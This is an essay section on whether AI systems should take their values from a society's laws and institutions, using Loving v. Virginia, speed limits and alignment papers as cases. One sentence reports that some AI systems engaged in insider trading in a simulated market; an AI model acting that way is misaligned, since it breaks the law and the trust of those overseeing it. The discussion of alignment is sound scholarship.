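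The written law may also differ from what officials enforce. In 1879, Connecticut made it a crime to use contraceptives. When the ban came before the US Supreme Court in 1961, Justice Felix Frankfurter could find only one earlier prosecution, and drugstores sold contraceptives openly. Yet legislators had repeatedly failed to pass a repeal. The Court struck the ban down in 1965, after the state prosecuted two people who ran a birth control clinic. A learner would infer strong disapproval from the statute but tolerance from how the police enforced it. Both inferences could be partly right if some legislators wanted to condemn contraception without punishing anybody for it.

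Some laws change behaviour even though many people break them. When states raised the speed limit to 65 mph, for example, actual speeds rose by only a quarter as much, presumably because many drivers had ignored the old limit. Records of arrests and fines would help show researchers which rules officials take seriously, but these records reflect the priorities of the police, which may differ from the public's.

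A law may govern people who had no vote on it. The economist Grant Miller found in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) that when American states gave women the vote in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, local governments soon spent much more on public health and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent. A researcher who used the earlier budgets to infer how much society valued children's health would have learned mostly what men were willing to spend on it.

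The children themselves could not vote before or after the reform. Most foreign residents, people abroad who breathe a country's pollution, and people not yet born cannot vote either. Many American states also stop some people with felony convictions from voting, so the electorate that chooses sentencing policy excludes some people who have served the sentences.

### The case for law over polls

A poll is not a perfect standard either. Respondents may never have thought about the question, and a single fact can change their answers, as happened when Lockwood and Weinzierl's respondents were shown who pays income tax. Majorities may also want lower taxes, more spending and a balanced budget, although no government can provide all three at once. Legislators have to choose, and at best they also hear evidence, answer objections and live with the result, so a statute may express a more considered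 judgment than a poll.

Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion gives some support to this argument. Before the vote, a citizens' assembly of 99 people, chosen to resemble the adult population, spent five weekends on the subject. The members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, then recommended much wider access. Many politicians thought this went too far, but the public voted by a large margin to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's considered judgment predicted the vote better than the old constitutional text did. But its members were ordinary citizens with time to study one question, so their success is not evidence that legislatures deliberate equally well.

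The defence is therefore stronger for a statute that followed long hearings and open debate than for a clause that a lobbyist wrote and few legislators read. Connecticut's ban on contraceptives may have been a considered judgment in 1879, but it was a poor guide to the state's views in 1961.

Institutions may also depart from public opinion on purpose, especially to protect minorities. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the US Supreme Court struck down laws against interracial marriage. Gallup found that 20 per cent of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people a year later, rising to 94 per cent by 2021. A system that corrected the 1967 ruling to match public opinion at the time would have removed a value that most Americans later accepted.

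A defender could say that the ruling did express the society's values in 1967, because the constitution promises everyone equal protection. Many people endorse a general principle but reject one of its consequences. Anyone inferring what such people value must decide whether the principle or the rejection counts for more. In a review of *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, Slobogin similarly asks whether criminal law should follow the people's will, the best theory or some combination of the two.

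But courts have also made rulings that conflict with what people later came to value. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman whom officials called feeble-minded. Independence from public opinion helped the judges protect a minority in *Loving*, but it does not guarantee that judges will do so. An observer at the time could not have waited decades to see which rulings people would come to admire.

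### Correcting for unequal influence

Nay defends law as a source of values only "if properly parsed", which presumably includes removing the effects of unequal power. A learner cannot do this from the laws alone. A sugar import limit and the ruling in *Loving* both benefit a small group against the wishes or interests of many others. To correct for the import limit but keep the ruling, the learner needs a reason to treat producers' profits and the freedom to marry differently.

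Surveys could help with part of the problem. A researcher could measure what each group wants, estimate how much each influenced policy, and calculate what the government would have done if all groups had had equal influence. Enns's work shows that estimating influence is hard, since very different patterns of influence can fit the same results. Le Grand and colleagues assumed each income group's power instead of estimating it. And if surveys are good enough to correct for unequal influence on the laws, the researcher might train the AI system on the surveys instead.

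The laws would still be useful where nobody has run a survey. A researcher could estimate how much the affluent influence laws on well-known issues, then assume the same influence on obscure issues and correct for it. But Stigler's argument suggests that small groups have their greatest advantage on questions the public does not notice, such as the definition of sugar in a customs schedule. A correction estimated from prominent issues would then be too small.

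Even a perfect measure of influence leaves the question of who should have had it. Imagine a town of 1,000 people that must decide whether to close a polluting furnace:

| Group | People | Preferred result |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who depend on the furnace for work | 400 | Keep it |
| Other adult citizens | 300 | Close it |
| Adult foreign residents | 100 | Close it |
| Children, whose lungs it harms | 200 | Close it |

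If every adult citizen counts equally, the furnace stays open by 400 to 300. If every adult resident counts, the result is a 400 to 400 tie, and if children count too, the furnace closes by 600 to 400. A researcher who says only that everybody should have equal influence still has to choose whom to count. She would also have to decide what children want, or what is good for them, and whether losing a job should count for more than breathing dirty air.

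She could try to take the answer from the society's own laws. Most democracies give each adult citizen one vote, so a learner could treat that rule as the society's view of fair influence and correct other laws to match it. This would avoid imposing a standard that the society has never accepted. But the law can also contain large exceptions to equal voting. The American constitution gives Wyoming and California two senators each, although California has more than 60 times as many people. The voting rule itself excludes children and foreigners. Somebody would first have to decide which of these rules express the society's idea of fairness and which result from the unequal power that she is trying to remove.

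## Whether an AI should adopt the values a society's institutions express

A researcher who knew exactly what a society valued would still not know what an AI system should do. The fact that Americans value cheap petrol does not imply that AI systems should help to keep petrol cheap, unless we add a premise about what ought to happen. Philosophers usually trace this gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume, who described it in 1740.

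### Evidence and authority

A developer can try to close the gap by treating institutions as evidence of what is right. This assumes that institutions get moral questions right more often than the other sources the developer could use. Alternatively, the developer can treat institutions as authorities whose decisions stand even when they are wrong, as a referee's do. This assumes that institutions are entitled to decide, and that their entitlement extends to what AI systems pursue.

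Which records matter depends on whether an AI treats them as evidence of what is right or as having authority. Dutch law, a repealed statute or a dissenting judgment may be good evidence of how Ohio should treat its tenants, but none of them has authority in Ohio. An Ohio statute that passed by one vote has full authority there but is weak evidence, because almost half the legislators thought it was a mistake. If legislators banned a drug because they thought it was deadly, and it turns out to be harmless, the ban is no longer a reason to think the drug should be illegal, but any authority it has lasts until the legislature repeals it.

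In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a vote is good evidence. If each of 101 legislators has a 55 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, that falls to about 16 per cent. Voting therefore magnifies prejudice as well as good judgment. The legislators' mistakes are also not independent if they all grew up with the same prejudice.

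If "right" just meant whatever a society accepts, there would be no gap between the two, but every reformer would be wrong until her society agreed with her, including those who opposed American laws against interracial marriage.

### Virginia in 1958

In June 1958 Mildred Jeter, who was Black, and Richard Loving, who was white, left Virginia to get married in Washington, D.C., because Virginia made it a crime for them to marry. Five weeks after they came home, the county sheriff arrested them in their bedroom. A judge sentenced them to a year in jail but suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state for 25 years.

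An AI system trained in 1958 on American institutional records would have learned that marriages between Black and white people were wrong. About half the states banned them. Virginia's highest court had upheld the state's ban in 1955, partly to protect the "racial integrity" of its citizens, and the US Supreme Court had then declined to intervene. Adding survey data would not have changed what the system learned, because Gallup found in 1958 that 94 per cent of Americans disapproved of these marriages and only 4 per cent approved.

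The proposal's other premises hold unusually well in this case. Virginia's legislature and courts pursued the same objective, the judges stated it openly, and most of the public shared it, although the state kept many Black citizens from voting. An AI that inferred the society's values from these laws and rulings would have inferred them accurately and still learned something terrible.

An AI that had adopted the value behind Virginia's ban on interracial marriage would have done more damage than one that merely obeyed the ban. The obedient system, working in a Virginia clerk's office, would have refused the Lovings a marriage licence. The other might also have kept Black and white users of a New York dating service apart, although New York let them marry.

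When the Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, it relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which had promised everyone the equal protection of the laws since 1868. An AI learning from the law in 1958 could have read the same words, but it would also have read *Pace v. Alabama* (1883). In that case, the Court allowed Alabama to punish adultery more harshly when one partner was Black and the other white, reasoning that this was equal treatment because both partners faced the same penalty. Virginia defended its marriage ban in the same way. Two more recent decisions weighed against such bans. In *Perez v. Sharp* (1948), California's highest court struck down that state's ban, and in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ended legal segregation in state schools.

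The record therefore supported two principles. One was that a law treats the races equally if it punishes both partners alike, and the other was that a state may not use race to keep one group beneath another. Dworkin would have asked the interpreter to choose the principle that gave the record its best moral justification. But a learner that took its sense of justice from the statutes and polls of 1958 would have had little reason to choose the second, which the Court adopted nine years later. At best, it might have noticed that the marriage bans fitted badly with *Brown* and treated the question as open.

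The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United States had voted for in 1948, gives adults the right to marry "without any limitation due to race". A learner looking for authority could have ignored the declaration because it was not binding, but it was still evidence that gave a reason to doubt Virginia's law.

### The argument from legitimacy

Nay does not claim that the law is always right. He thinks that society is probably more ethical than it was in earlier generations and hopes that it will improve further. His case for using law rests mainly on authority, and its steps are roughly these:

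1. People disagree about ethics, and no ethical theory is precise enough or widely enough accepted to settle their disagreements.
2. An AI system that affects many people needs a standard that they all have some reason to accept.
3. In a democracy, people accept the procedures that make law, even when they dislike the result.
4. No other source of values comes from such a procedure.
5. Law is therefore the only legitimate public source of values for AI.

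Nay points out that courts test legal rules in real disputes, while ethical theories have no agreed test. People who dislike a law can complain to their representatives, but they have no similar recourse against a philosophy that a company has built into its product. To use ethics instead, developers would need something like a "council on AI ethics" whose decisions everyone affected would respect, which he considers hopelessly impractical. He also argues that law would keep very capable systems answerable to people. Judges already settle disputes whose technical details they don't understand, so they could rule on the conduct of a system more intelligent than they are. He sees no comparable body that could rule on such a system's ethical reasoning.

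The first step is true of moral theories but less true of particular cases. Philosophers who disagree about whether only consequences matter still agree that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Lawyers disagree too, but law differs from philosophy in that a court can end the dispute. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, that people accept the procedures.

People who accept a democratic decision may be accepting less than the argument requires. Democratic procedures settle what people must do but leave them free to think that the law is a mistake. For example, a voter who loses a referendum on alcohol tax agrees to pay the tax without agreeing that drinking is bad or that her AI assistant should steer her away from alcohol.

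The gap is wider for values that a researcher infers from the record. State legislatures voted for a 65 mph speed limit, but not for the $1.54 million per additional death that two economists later inferred from it. If a law's authority comes from the procedure that produced it, only the speed limit has that authority. The argument from legitimacy is therefore a stronger case for a system that obeys the law than for one that adopts the values behind it. Someone who wants to train AI on inferred values has to defend them as evidence instead, and needs some reason to think the legislatures struck the right balance.

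The fourth step is also open to doubt. A legislature that wanted to decide how AI systems behave could pass a statute on the subject, and nobody would have to infer its wishes from laws on other subjects, such as the tax code. Other procedures might come to be accepted over time, as elections were.

Nay replies to examples like Virginia by arguing that law has a built-in way to improve. A system that followed the law would have changed its view of the Lovings' marriage in June 1967, whereas a system with a fixed ethical theory might never have changed. This is an advantage, but the system would need to know which laws courts had invalidated. Alabama's constitution still contained a ban on interracial marriage until 2000, when about 40 per cent of voters wanted to keep it. The law also improved because some people rejected its values. If AI systems that summarised the news, taught children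 and advised lawyers had all adopted the values of 1958, the Lovings might have found it harder to get a lawyer.

### Law as a lower bound

Kolt and colleagues make the more modest claim that respecting the law is necessary for an AI system to be safe and ethical but not sufficient, because law covers only a small part of what a community values. Developers would need other sources for values that the law leaves out, such as concern for users' long-term health.

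This position holds as long as most of what the law forbids is worth avoiding, as fraud, theft and computer hacking are. Law need not be the only legitimate source of values, or even an accurate description of what people value. Kolt and colleagues note that some AI systems have already engaged in insider trading, though in a simulated market.

The bound has exceptions. Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned system must clearly refuse to comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They also note that courts excuse some violations and that civil disobedience can be the right thing to do. By their standard, a system in Virginia should have given the Lovings a licence. But it would first have had to recognise the ban on interracial marriage as discrimination, and Virginia's judges denied that it was.

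They suggest that international human rights could supply the exceptions, which would have worked in this case. They find it harder to say what a system should do about a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little power to change it. They also worry that systems that choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. A legislature can discipline or overlook one clerk who ignores a statute, but if every clerk's office uses the same AI system and it ignores the statute, the system's developer has in effect repealed the law.

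### Legal wrongs, borders and machines

Much wrongdoing is legal. The law seldom punishes someone for lying to a friend or for breaking a promise to visit a dying parent. It can also permit graver wrongs. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) cites an incident in Afghanistan described by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. A girl of about five was scouting for the Taliban, and the laws of war may have allowed his team to kill her. Even if the law would allow a machine to shoot her, it does not follow that the machine should. This is a serious objection to taking all of an AI system's values from law, but not to using law as a lower bound.

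Legal systems also conflict. The Lovings' marriage was lawful in Washington but a crime in their home county, a few hours' drive away. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply to an AI system, including where it operates and where its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. Courts have rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law applies to a contract or an accident, but no such rules exist for choosing between two societies' values. It may also be much harder to change how a system values a life when it crosses a border than to have it look up a different speed limit.

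Both versions of the argument from legitimacy are about democracies, so they give developers no reason to adopt the values expressed by the institutions of a country without free elections. It is also unclear from the argument how fair a procedure must be for its results to count. Virginia, for example, held regular elections in 1958 but charged a poll tax that kept many poor and Black citizens from voting.

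Finally, lawmakers wrote their rules for people, and officials catch only some of those who break them. Suppose that illegal parking does $10 of harm and wardens catch one offender in ten. A city that wants drivers to bear the full cost will set the fine at $100. An AI system that treated the fine as a measure of the harm would overestimate the harm tenfold, and might let an ambulance wait rather than block a driveway. Other rules are lenient only because people are slow. City councils didn't need to limit how many letters a person could send when each took an hour to write, but an AI system could send a million in a morning. Kolt and colleagues warn that conduct that is harmless when people do it may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Legal concepts such as intent are also hard to apply to a machine.

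### Other sources of values

Nay borrows from the researcher Seth Baum three questions that any source of values for AI raises: whose ethical views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Societies already answer these questions for law through voting laws and legislatures, though not always well. Developers who choose a source other than law have to answer them for themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on moral judgments that nearly everyone shares. They collected more than 130,000 examples, many of them short stories about everyday life, to test whether language models could predict people's judgments. One such judgment is that picking up a penny from the street is usually fine, but taking cash from a wallet lying there is not. Paid workers wrote most of the examples, others relabelled them, and the researchers discarded any the workers disagreed on. The longer stories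 came from an online forum, and the researchers kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. They intended the collection mainly as a test and considered it too small to teach a model ethics reliably.

Their method assumes that agreement is a sign of truth, or at least a safe starting point. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Indian workers later agreed with 93.9 per cent of the labels for everyday morality, which suggests that much of the agreement extends beyond those countries. But the filter removes disputed questions, where a system most needs guidance, and it cannot remove a prejudice that almost everyone shares. Among Americans who gave Gallup an opinion in 1958, about 96 per cent disapproved of interracial marriage. A story about the Lovings' marriage would have passed the 95 per cent filter with the label "wrong", unless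 the researchers had removed it as too political.

Public deliberation is meant to improve people's judgments as well as record them. Kolt and colleagues mention projects that drew principles for AI systems from members of the public. In one, Anthropic and a non-profit organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. This approach assumes that the participants can represent everyone the system affects and that discussion improves their views. The results also have to be precise enough to use. For example, the project's statement that the AI should be fun would do little to help a system decide between two patients.

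*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the trouble begins with how developers represent values. Revealed preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fashions. A person who puts her career before her family may be ambitious or afraid of her parents, and her choices look the same either way. Written principles can express reasons, but people also fill them with slogans, and a phrase such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an AI tutor should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. The paper considers law better than plain text in this respect because law comes with precedents, methods of interpretation and duties attached to particular roles.

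Their alternative is what they call thick models of value, which record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. In one interview method they describe, participants consider how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion. The interviewer, a language model, asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, rather than whether they are for or against abortion. One person might look for compassion, and another for whether the girl has somebody to talk to. People who disagree about abortion may still agree on many of these considerations.

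Edelman and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the institutional record. Political pressure makes schools concentrate on test scores, so public debate is about how to raise them, and people never properly express their wish for creative or well-rounded citizens. A system that learned from school budgets would conclude that little besides scores mattered. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align institutions and AI systems with people's values at the same time, instead of copying values from one to the other.

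Edelman and colleagues assume that a researcher can separate values from mere preferences without deciding which values are correct. They propose, for example, that a new value is an improvement if the person who adopts it can see that it corrects an error in the old one. A system could then treat the abolition of slavery as progress and not just a change of taste. But Virginia's judges also had reasons, and would have said that *Loving* was the error. A thick model would show more clearly what the two sides disagreed about, but it wouldn't settle who was right. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

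Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of the paper's main contributors, had argued with three other researchers in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of anybody's preferences. An AI tutor would follow the standards of good tutoring, and an AI accountant those of honest accounting. This avoids the need for one set of values for everything, because people who disagree about religion or taxes can often agree on what a good tutor does. But the approach assumes that the role itself is acceptable. In Virginia in 1958, a county clerk who met the standards of the job would have refused to marry an interracial couple like the Lovings. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors can answer that the people a role affects must be able to agree to its standards, and that the Lovings could not have agreed to the clerk's, but this requirement has to come from a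 view about fairness and not from the role.

### Target, constraint or audit

A developer can use inferred values without basing every decision on them. Suppose a state's past spending on roads implies that it will pay up to $3 million to prevent a death, while the highway agency's manual recommends $10 million. An AI system is evaluating a crash barrier that would cost $5 million per death prevented.

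If the inferred value is the system's target, the system rejects the barrier. If the value is only a constraint, the system follows the manual and builds the barrier, but it must not reject any project that costs less than $3 million per death prevented. In an audit, the system reports that the agency's spending does not match its manual and asks officials which figure they meant, without basing any decision on the inferred value.

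The harm from a mistaken inference depends on how the inferred value is used. Officials may have turned down expensive barriers only because they had run out of money, and would otherwise pay $10 million. A system with $3 million as its target would then leave dangerous roads without barriers for years. As a constraint, the $3 million figure would do no harm here, because it is lower than the one in the manual. In an audit, an official would spend an hour in a meeting explaining the mistake.

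Only the first use requires all four premises of the proposal. A constraint requires a reason to think the limit is worth respecting, which is easiest to find for prohibitions that protect people. Using law as a constraint is close to Nay's view of public law as knowledge of what AI systems should not do, and to Kolt and colleagues' lower bound. But a prohibition can still enforce an injustice, as Virginia's marriage ban did.

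An audit doesn't require assuming that the institution's values are right or that the public shares them. Björkegren and colleagues proposed auditing as a use for the values they inferred from PROGRESA. Audits work best for values that nobody has noticed, such as a low weight on consumers in pesticide decisions. An audit would have done little for the Lovings, because Virginia's officials knew what their law did and approved of it.

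Developers could also audit an AI system by giving it thousands of choices between road projects, using McFadden's method to estimate the price it puts on a life, and comparing the result with the state's own record. A large difference would be a reason to investigate both, since either could be wrong. A close match would be less informative, because both could be wrong. For example, a system that matched Virginia's record on marriage in 1958 would have supported the state's ban on interracial marriage.
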